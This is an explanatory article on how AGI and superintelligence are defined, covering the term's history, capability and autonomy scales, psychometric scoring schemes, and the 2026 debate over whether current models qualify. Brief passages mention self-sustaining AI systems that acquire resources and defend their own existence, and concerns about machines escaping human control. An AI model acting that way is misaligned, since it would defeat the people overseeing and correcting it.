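# Definitions of AGI and superintelligence: breadth of ability, single agents and moving goalposts

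## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and the parts of the definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across the range of tasks that people do with their minds. Superintelligence is AI far above human level across nearly all of those tasks. Most people who write about the subject would accept both definitions but want to add to them. They commonly add that AGI is a single agent that brings all these abilities together, makes plans and carries them out. Superintelligence is then the same kind of agent, far above human level.

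The composite definition has four clauses, which concern level (as good as which humans?), breadth (at which tasks?), integration (must one system have all the abilities?) and planning (must the system pursue goals?). The clauses are separable, and people accept some while rejecting others, so two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, replied that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

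### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated weapons production would make peace between equally armed rivals unstable, and used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for the kind of AI that could run such factories without people. The term meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that were "usable" almost anywhere in industry or war where the work would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

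Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently around 2002. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI under the working title "Real AI". He expected the title to be controversial because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the research institute MIRI. He emailed friends for alternatives, Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. The term "Strong AI" already existed, but it implied that all other programs were weak, even the chess computer Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

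The name "AGI" was a protest against AI research that did not aim directly at general intelligence, which Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, called "run-of-the-mill". Pei Wang, another researcher in the same circle, wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that for many of these researchers AGI is the original "AI", with a G added because "AI" had come to mean problem-specific work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembered the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games, though the games later helped the field advance.

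The term was meant to convey breadth from the start, but its original uses left the other parts of the definition much less settled. Gubrud describes the systems as "usable", which suggests that someone else supplies the purpose.

### Level and breadth

Level of ability is easy to confuse with breadth because the phrase "human-level AI" usually covers both. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were barely articulate, but they could attempt nearly any task.

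A definition that uses only these two clauses has a simple form. Let $T$ be the set of tasks that count, $s(t)$ the system's score on task $t$, and $h(t)$ the score of the human it has to match. The system is AGI if

$$\frac{|\{t \in T : s(t) \ge h(t)\}|}{|T|} \ge p$$

for some required share $p$. Everything contentious is in the choice of $T$, $h$ and $p$. A well-known 2023 framework from Google DeepMind grades systems from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled human, up to "Superhuman". Scientific American noted that the framework does not fix which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human benchmark. Those are the same three quantities.

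Definitions differ in $h$, the human level against which AI is compared. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that AGI is commonly defined as matching or exceeding human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. An AI with the skills of an untrained adult could satisfy a lenient reading of "human-level" but fall far short of METR's definition. Some authors use a different comparison for superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a superintelligence outperforms collective human expertise, which is a far higher bar than beating any one expert.

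The phrase "the range of tasks a human can do" is similarly ambiguous. It might mean the tasks that one person can do, or all the tasks that at least one person can do. No individual is a competent surgeon, tax lawyer, Tamil poet and bridge engineer. A machine that was all of these at the ordinary professional standard would match human level on each task but have a wider range of skills than anyone who has ever lived. AI systems also tend to have jagged profiles, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so a single verdict on a system's level can hide large differences between tasks.

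The list of tasks in $T$ has shrunk over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions then dropped the physical world. By her account, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and eventually of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

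Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every choice about what a definition of AGI includes is a value judgement, even when it is presented as technical. OpenAI's charter, for instance, counts only economically valuable work. Leaving out physical tasks ranks the mental above the physical, and convenience is a weak justification because physical tasks seem no harder to test. They are right that these are choices, but some choices can be better than others once the purpose is clear. An economist who wants to predict wages, for example, has good reason to count paid work.

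The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but for related reasons they are bad at long-term planning. This is an objection to any definition that requires a general system to be good at everything, but Wang points out that no AGI project has proposed that. Researchers' interpretations of the "G" include solving every problem humans can solve, solving every computable problem, and being able to *try* any problem the system can represent, with no promise of success. Goertzel also concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, but adds that some are more general than others, and that comparison is enough for the breadth clause.

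### Integration and planning

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains the integration clause by comparison with a person, who can learn ball games, mathematics and a street trade "all in a single package", and says a general AI should be like that. Such a system can still be made of separate parts. Wang describes three ways in which researchers have tried to build one: developing separate functions and then connecting them, designing an overall architecture and filling it with modules, or extending a single core technique step by step. People in the field count all three as AGI research, though only the third produces a machine that is not assembled from separate parts.

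It is better to understand integration as the ability to combine skills on one task than as a ban on components. Suppose a contract contains an arithmetical error that favours the other side. A system has to read the legal prose, redo the calculation, recognise why the error matters and write a letter that raises it without alleging fraud. Separate programs that are excellent at law, arithmetic and correspondence may still fail if the result of the calculation never reaches the program that writes the letter.

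The planning clause has a precedent in Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, which Todd quotes as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On that definition, anything intelligent is already an agent with goals, so requiring planning adds little. Gubrud's definition leaves goals out, as does the short one in Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, which refers only to an ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge.

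Many authors use the word "autonomy" here, but being autonomous is not quite the same as being a planning agent. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre contrasted tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something" with systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, which he described as the ability to pursue goals independently. This description combines two properties. Autonomy in the narrower sense is how far a system works without human instruction or approval at each step. A planning agent is a system that chooses sequences of actions by their expected effect on a goal, and acts on them. A thermostat runs for years without instructions but does not plan. An assistant that works out a whole itinerary but needs a person's approval before every booking plans well but has little autonomy.

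### Kinds of definition

It helps to know what sort of definition of AGI someone is using before objecting to it. A stipulated definition fixes a meaning by declaration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) offers the made-up word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given that definition, "raimexes are rational" is certain, and nobody can refute it by finding an irrational being. A stipulated definition therefore can't be false, though it can be useless. METR's stricter definition is stipulated, since METR only announces how it will use the term.

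A descriptive definition, such as Stanford HAI's, has to fit the way people already use the word. Philosophers test such definitions with counterexamples, both actual and hypothetical. Actual cases settle little for AGI because people disagree about whether any exist, so the argument relies heavily on imagined machines.

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. Percy Bridgman, the physicist behind the idea, had reached pressures that broke every existing gauge, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant at those levels. He answered, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon with light are different operations, so strictly they define two concepts of length. We can still call both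 "length" because the results agree wherever both methods work.

Philosophers now regard this as too extreme for a theory of meaning, but it is a useful warning about AGI tests. Instead of the coffee test, some proposals listed by METR would declare AGI when AI generates $100 billion in profits or when world output grows by 10% a year. These three tests need not agree. A company could earn $100 billion from software that could not pass the coffee test. By Bridgman's rule, the tests define three concepts that share a name, without the overlap that excuses using one name for different measures of length.

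Most serious proposals combine description and stipulation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can do its job. He gave four criteria for a good replacement, all matters of degree. It should be exact, and similar enough to the old concept to work in most of the old cases. It should also be fruitful, so that people can use it to state general laws or connect it with established theories. Finally, it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Similarity can be sacrificed when there is something to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement on Carnap, gives the example of "fish", which covered whales until biologists adopted a more useful concept that excluded them.

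Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, judged the field's main definitions by these criteria because a definition influences the path of research. Chen (2026) did the same with six definitions of intelligence, from IQ tests to learning efficiency. *Working Definition*, a page from an online book on intelligence, acknowledges that the criteria conflict. Everyday words are hard to define exactly, so a more exact definition tends to be less similar to ordinary usage. The profit test, for example, is exact and simple, but a narrow program that sold well enough would pass it. "Can do what a human can" is closer to ordinary usage but inexact.

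How fruitful a definition is depends on what its user wants to find out. Someone who studies labour markets may need only level and breadth, while someone who worries about machines escaping human control will want to know which systems plan. Carnap accepted this because he thought that no replacement is the *correct* one and that several can coexist for different purposes. Peter Strawson objected that to replace an old concept with a neater one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that the original problem often came from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that nothing is lost if the problem disappears. His answer seems fair when everybody can see the swap, but weaker when a company meets its own exact definition of AGI and the public still understands the word in its old, vague sense.

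### Four imagined systems

Because the argument depends on imagined machines, a few examples that differ in known ways will help. Suppose the following four machines all draw on expert-level skill across the same wide range of office and scientific work, and a small museum wants to use each of them to put on an exhibition.

The *answerer* is one model that replies to any question and never acts. It has no harness, which is the software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. When the curator asks how to mount the exhibition, the answerer writes a superb plan, with a budget and draft letters to the owners of the paintings. The curator then has to send the letters and, if an owner refuses, come back and explain the whole situation again.

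The *switchboard* is a thousand specialist programs behind a single interface. One drafts insurance contracts, another estimates transport costs, another writes wall labels, and none can do another's work. A simple router matches each request to a program and does nothing else. The programs share no information, so the curator divides the project into pieces and carries the results from one program to the next.

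The *company* is a team of agents, one of which coordinates the others. The curator states the aim once. The coordinator then divides the work among the other agents, compares their results and sends back what does not fit. For example, if the transport agent finds that a crate is too large for the van, the budget agent gets the new transport cost. No member has the whole range of skills. The coordinator is good at delegation but would handle the insurance contract badly. An operator can replace any member halfway through, and the work continues from the shared files.

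The *long-running agent* is a single system with the whole range of skills and a memory that lasts for months. Its goal is to open the exhibition by October within the budget, and it chooses each action by how much it expects that action to contribute. It can work without the curator from March to August, sending the letters itself, paying the deposits, and looking for another painting when an owner says no.

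## The view that broad human-level performance is enough

The museum's answerer never sends a letter or books a van, but its advice is as good as an expert's on everything from insurance to wall labels. It would count as AGI under several of the best-known definitions, which depend only on how many cognitive tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Defenders of these definitions treat planning as another ability to test, which the answerer can demonstrate by writing a plan, and autonomy as a decision about how to use the system.

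### Generality and skill

The least demanding version of the view requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, however, language and reasoning can be separated, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave them able to do mathematics and play chess. He replies that language models have no clean separation between the two, so there is no fixed limit to what users can ask them to do.

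In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) agree that generality is essential but think that skill matters too. On their view, a model that can attempt code or mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet qualify as AGI. This seems right, because otherwise a system that gave fluent wrong answers to every question would be as much an AGI as one that answered correctly.

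Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier proposals, including Turing's test and a challenge to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

- Judge capabilities rather than processes. A system does not have to be conscious or think as people do.
- Measure both generality and performance.
- Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, for example by learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.
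- Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. A law against AI doctors would not make a medical model any less able.
- Choose tasks that people value in real life, even when they are hard to score automatically.
- Describe a path with several levels instead of a single finish line.

Their framework rates performance and generality separately. Below the levels in this table is a level 0, "No AI", for things like calculator software.

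| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
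| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so an English writing task needs a sample of people literate and fluent in English. This determines $h(t)$, the human score to match in the earlier formula for level and breadth. For a Competent AGI, it is the median skilled adult's score at task $t$. Morris and colleagues give no figure for the required share $p$, but they expect it to be very high and still below 100%, because people have gaps too. They don't propose a benchmark, but recommend a "living" one to which testers keep adding tasks. They also suggest that finding a few tasks that people can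 typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. But if $p$ is below 100%, a few failures don't seem to be enough.

In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots as Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Its September 2025 revision still listed Competent AGI as unachieved. Todd agreed in spring 2026, arguing that models were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating visually and dealing with people trying to cheat them.

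Todd also defends comparing AI with skilled people, because employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. This standard is demanding, though, since no individual matches the median professional in every field.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A tool automates small parts of a task that a person controls. A consultant does substantial work, but only when somebody asks it to, while an agent is fully autonomous.

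The two scales are separate because greater capability allows new ways of using a system but does not determine which one people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves perfectly, a driving examiner will still want the candidate to drive. Similarly, a museum could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant. The risk depends on both scales, so a regulator could not assess it from the performance level alone.

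There is a further reason to keep autonomy out of the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous". If autonomy were essential, a company could stop a system from being an AGI by requiring a person to press a button before each action. The system's abilities would be the same, so it seems odd to say that it had lost its general intelligence.

The two scales are partly linked. Morris and colleagues expect the more autonomous uses to work well only if a system has strong metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to consult a human. They also consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. A question-answering system that forgot everything after each conversation could give excellent advice and still struggle to meet that requirement.

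### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies much of what the DeepMind framework leaves open. Its 33 authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and measure this with tasks adapted from tests that psychologists use on people.

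Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a synthesis of more than a century of research on mental tests. Psychologists gave people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical and sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains out of the rest, each worth 10% of the total.

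| Domain | Examples of what testers look for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, working out a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
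| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, planning is worth one point out of 100, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%. The sample question asks for a 14-day route through three European cities that uses only the available flights and meets a friend on the right dates. GPT-5 earned the point. The test does not check whether a system would go on to book the flights. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", for systems that can operate indefinitely,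 acquire resources and defend their existence, and they think some types of these systems could arrive before or after AGI.

GPT-5's most serious weakness is long-term memory storage, where it scored zero on every part, as GPT-4 had. Any colleague could answer the questions, such as the name of somebody they met yesterday or the ending of a draft they read. Developers often compensate by putting a huge amount of text into the model's working memory, and they give it a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive and stop working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

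This is in tension with the principle of judging capabilities rather than processes. If a model keeps good notes and can tell the curator next week what they agreed today, it has passed the memory test, however it did so. Workarounds should therefore be criticized only for failing at long tasks, which testers can check. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a suitable harness to do better on memory, though not to reach 100% on every domain.

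A system's score can depend heavily on whether the harness counts as part of the system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher score is more useful to a museum that wants to know what it can buy, provided it can get that harness, while the lower one better suits someone studying the model by itself.

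There are no published totals on the ten domains for 2026 models. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026. The nearest substitute is an index of general capability from the research institute Epoch AI, on which scores rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index shows steady progress, but it has no score for a well-educated adult, so it cannot replace the missing totals.

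The human standard is also stricter than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, not just a person with a degree. A blind historian would lose all ten points for visual processing and some of those for working memory. That wouldn't mean the historian lacked general intelligence, so a score below 100% can't by itself show that a machine lacks it.

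### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90.$$

Its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, is

$$(100^9 \times 0)^{1/10} = 0.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a high average can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 90% overall and 0% on memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

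Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should change. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, whereas general intelligence in Fourati's view requires adequate ability in all of them, which he calls coherence. His measure starts from the generalised mean of the $n$ domain scores $s_i$:

$$A_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

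At $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower $p$ is, the more the weakest domains pull the result down. Fourati does not pick one value of $p$ but averages over the range from $-1$ to 1:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} A_p \, dp$$

GPT-5 scores 58 at $p = 1$ (Fourati's figure is one point above the published total), 50 at $p = 0.5$, 16 at $p = 0$, and about 0 at $p = -0.5$ and below. Its overall score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

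The figure of 16 is somewhat suspect, because one of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would have given a geometric mean of about 31, and one billionth about 8. The overall score of 24% is much less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

The bigger assumption is that all ten domains are indispensable. With a true zero in any domain, $A_p$ is zero for every $p \le 0$, which is half of the range. The system with nine perfect domains and one empty one therefore scores 90 on the arithmetic mean but only about 36 on Fourati's measure. The lower score may be reasonable for a machine with no memory, which could not run an exhibition project for a week without help, and the arithmetic mean seems to rate that machine too highly. But a deaf mathematician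 with full marks everywhere else would also get 36 at most on Fourati's measure, which is absurd. Neither formula accounts for what a particular gap prevents someone from doing, which is what we need to know.

The score also depends on how we divide the mind into domains. The standard list of 16 broad abilities counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge those two domains, GPT-5 scores 20 for memory instead of a 0 and a 40. For the same answers, its arithmetic mean rises slightly, from 57 to 61 over the nine domains, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54.

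Finer divisions have the opposite effect. When Fourati took geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's reasoning score dropped from 70 to 19, and its auditory score from 60 to nearly zero. He concludes that even 24% is generous. But almost anyone will score zero in some categories if they are narrow enough. Many intelligent people can't keep a beat, for example. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, where two versions of the model scored 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale.

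Averages work better for people than for machines because human abilities tend to be correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not simply to the number of things someone can do. He treated 19 language models like people taking a battery of tests and found that a single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies.

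By this standard the models look more general than people, but part of the effect is an artefact of newer models being better than older ones at nearly everything and of models learning from similar data. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% for the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived, though the later group had only four models. Scores can also be correlated across domains even when every model lacks an ability. If every model scores zero for memory storage, scores in that domain don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything.

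### The argument that current models already qualify

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society observes that neither gave a definition. Seven months earlier, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, had reached a similar conclusion in a comment in the journal Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen et al., 2026). The comment starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

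They begin by removing requirements that people don't meet either. Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the university, lists perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking and superhuman ability. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. We judge this from what people say and do, without inspecting their brains. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
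3. We should apply the same standard to machines.
4. Current language models provide more evidence of this kind than we normally require of a person.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

In the fourth step, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, the level of the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, includes gold medals in international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the best models have met the first two, and that the third is irrelevant because hardly any human meets it.

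Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, who may be good at two or three things and ordinary at the rest. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind instead compare it, task by task, with people who have the skill in question, so a model could easily pass the first comparison and fail the second. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a performance-based definition supported this claim. The approaches of DeepMind and of Hendrycks and colleagues did not, even though they also leave out agency.

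Chen and colleagues argue that agency is unnecessary for intelligence. They use the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which would still be intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when someone asked. According to the passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they accept that models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task, but they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate question.

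The example makes a persuasive case that a system can be intelligent without ever speaking first. If the answerer gave the curator brilliant advice for a year, it would be strange to deny that it was intelligent. Will Conner, one of the readers who replied at Daily Nous, objects that this does not settle the matter for *general* intelligence. General intelligence may plausibly require a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Someone who believes this will say that the oracle is intelligent but not generally so, and the example gives them little reason to change their mind.

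Daniel Story, another reader, found an inconsistency in how the comment treats physical abilities. Chen and colleagues call requiring them an anthropocentric bias, and give the example of an alien who communicates only by radio. But their own definition refers to the tasks humans can do, so it is also anthropocentric, and the alien might be highly intelligent and still not satisfy it. Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

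The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the second and third steps. A large enough look-up table could in principle contain a good reply to every possible typed conversation without being intelligent, so the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Someone who defines AGI by capability can accept this and keep the definition, because an employer who could consult such a table would get the same work from it. But "intelligence" in "artificial general intelligence" then no longer means quite what it does in ordinary speech.

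Maudlin's point about evidence is harder to avoid. When we infer intelligence from a person's answers, we rely on what we know about people, including that this one isn't secretly using a phone. The same answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine with a different history. Similarly, a good exam result shows less about what a student understands if the student has already seen the answers. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, so success on familiar problems is weaker evidence that they will succeed on unfamiliar ones. Taking this into account is not a bias, and the obvious remedy is to test models on new problems.

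### Benchmarks, novelty and reliability

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing benchmark scores with general intelligence. Benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled conditions, and companies can train their models to do well on them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that general intelligence requires flexibility and reliability when conditions change, and that people who now say AGI has arrived have weakened the term.

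Their history is partly right, since flexibility was central for many early AGI researchers. But they also count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards, although Gubrud's 1997 definition does not mention goals. The 2025 definition that Marcus co-authored does not mention them either, and it gives no points for autonomy.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that different processes lie behind similar outputs. Someone who cares only about capabilities can ignore the processes but not the misplaced confidence, because Morris and colleagues include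 awareness of one's own limits among the metacognitive abilities that AGI needs. The misplaced confidence also weakens Chen and colleagues' reply to the objection that models hallucinate, or invent facts. They correctly say that people have false memories too, but as one reader at Daily Nous remarked, a professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky.

Results from later in 2026 have made some of the critics' factual claims out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, including some from Paul Erdős's list, saying that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That was reasonable for those examples. But by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution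 to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model generated the solution, and Astra then formalised and verified the proof. AGI Society rightly adds that what two models achieve together is not evidence about either one alone.

The claim that models are brittle in unfamiliar conditions also needs revising. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions in words, so a system has to discover the goal by exploring, and memorised answers help little. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer Maudlin's objection, and it supports Chen and colleagues' view. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

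The complaint about reliability is better supported. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built from business cases, reports a similar gap. Claude Fable 5 earned 88% of the available marks on average but gave complete answers only 51% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same results, 88% and 50%. A client may not consider this the work of a strong professional, despite the high average, because about half the answers have gaps that the client must find and fill.

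Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is less relevant to this debate. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms have made meaningful returns from it. A forecast made in 2025 is not evidence of what a model from late 2026 can do. Slow adoption can also have legal and organisational causes, which is why Morris and colleagues chose to measure potential rather than deployment. Low returns are relevant if they occur because the models keep making mistakes, but reliability tests are more direct evidence of that.

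The remaining objection is that current models lack persistent goals, and better scores can't resolve it. Chen and colleagues accept that models wait for someone to give them a task, but they deny that this affects whether the models are generally intelligent.

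## The view that general intelligence belongs to a goal-pursuing agent

Chen and colleagues' claim that intelligence does not require autonomy conflicts with definitions that equate intelligence with success at achieving goals. Legg and Hutter gave the most exact of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, kept what they saw as the essential features, and turned them into a formula for measuring the intelligence of any machine.

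Their definition requires an agent, an environment in which it can act, and a goal. They allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without a goal, but they set such intelligence aside because nobody could observe it and it would make no practical difference.

### A score for achieving goals

An agent has to find out what its goal is. Engineers could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one, and explaining a goal in words doesn't work well even with a dog. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In a narrow sense every agent therefore has the same goal, but earning the reward might mean winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

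The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and this continues indefinitely. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
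- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
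- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

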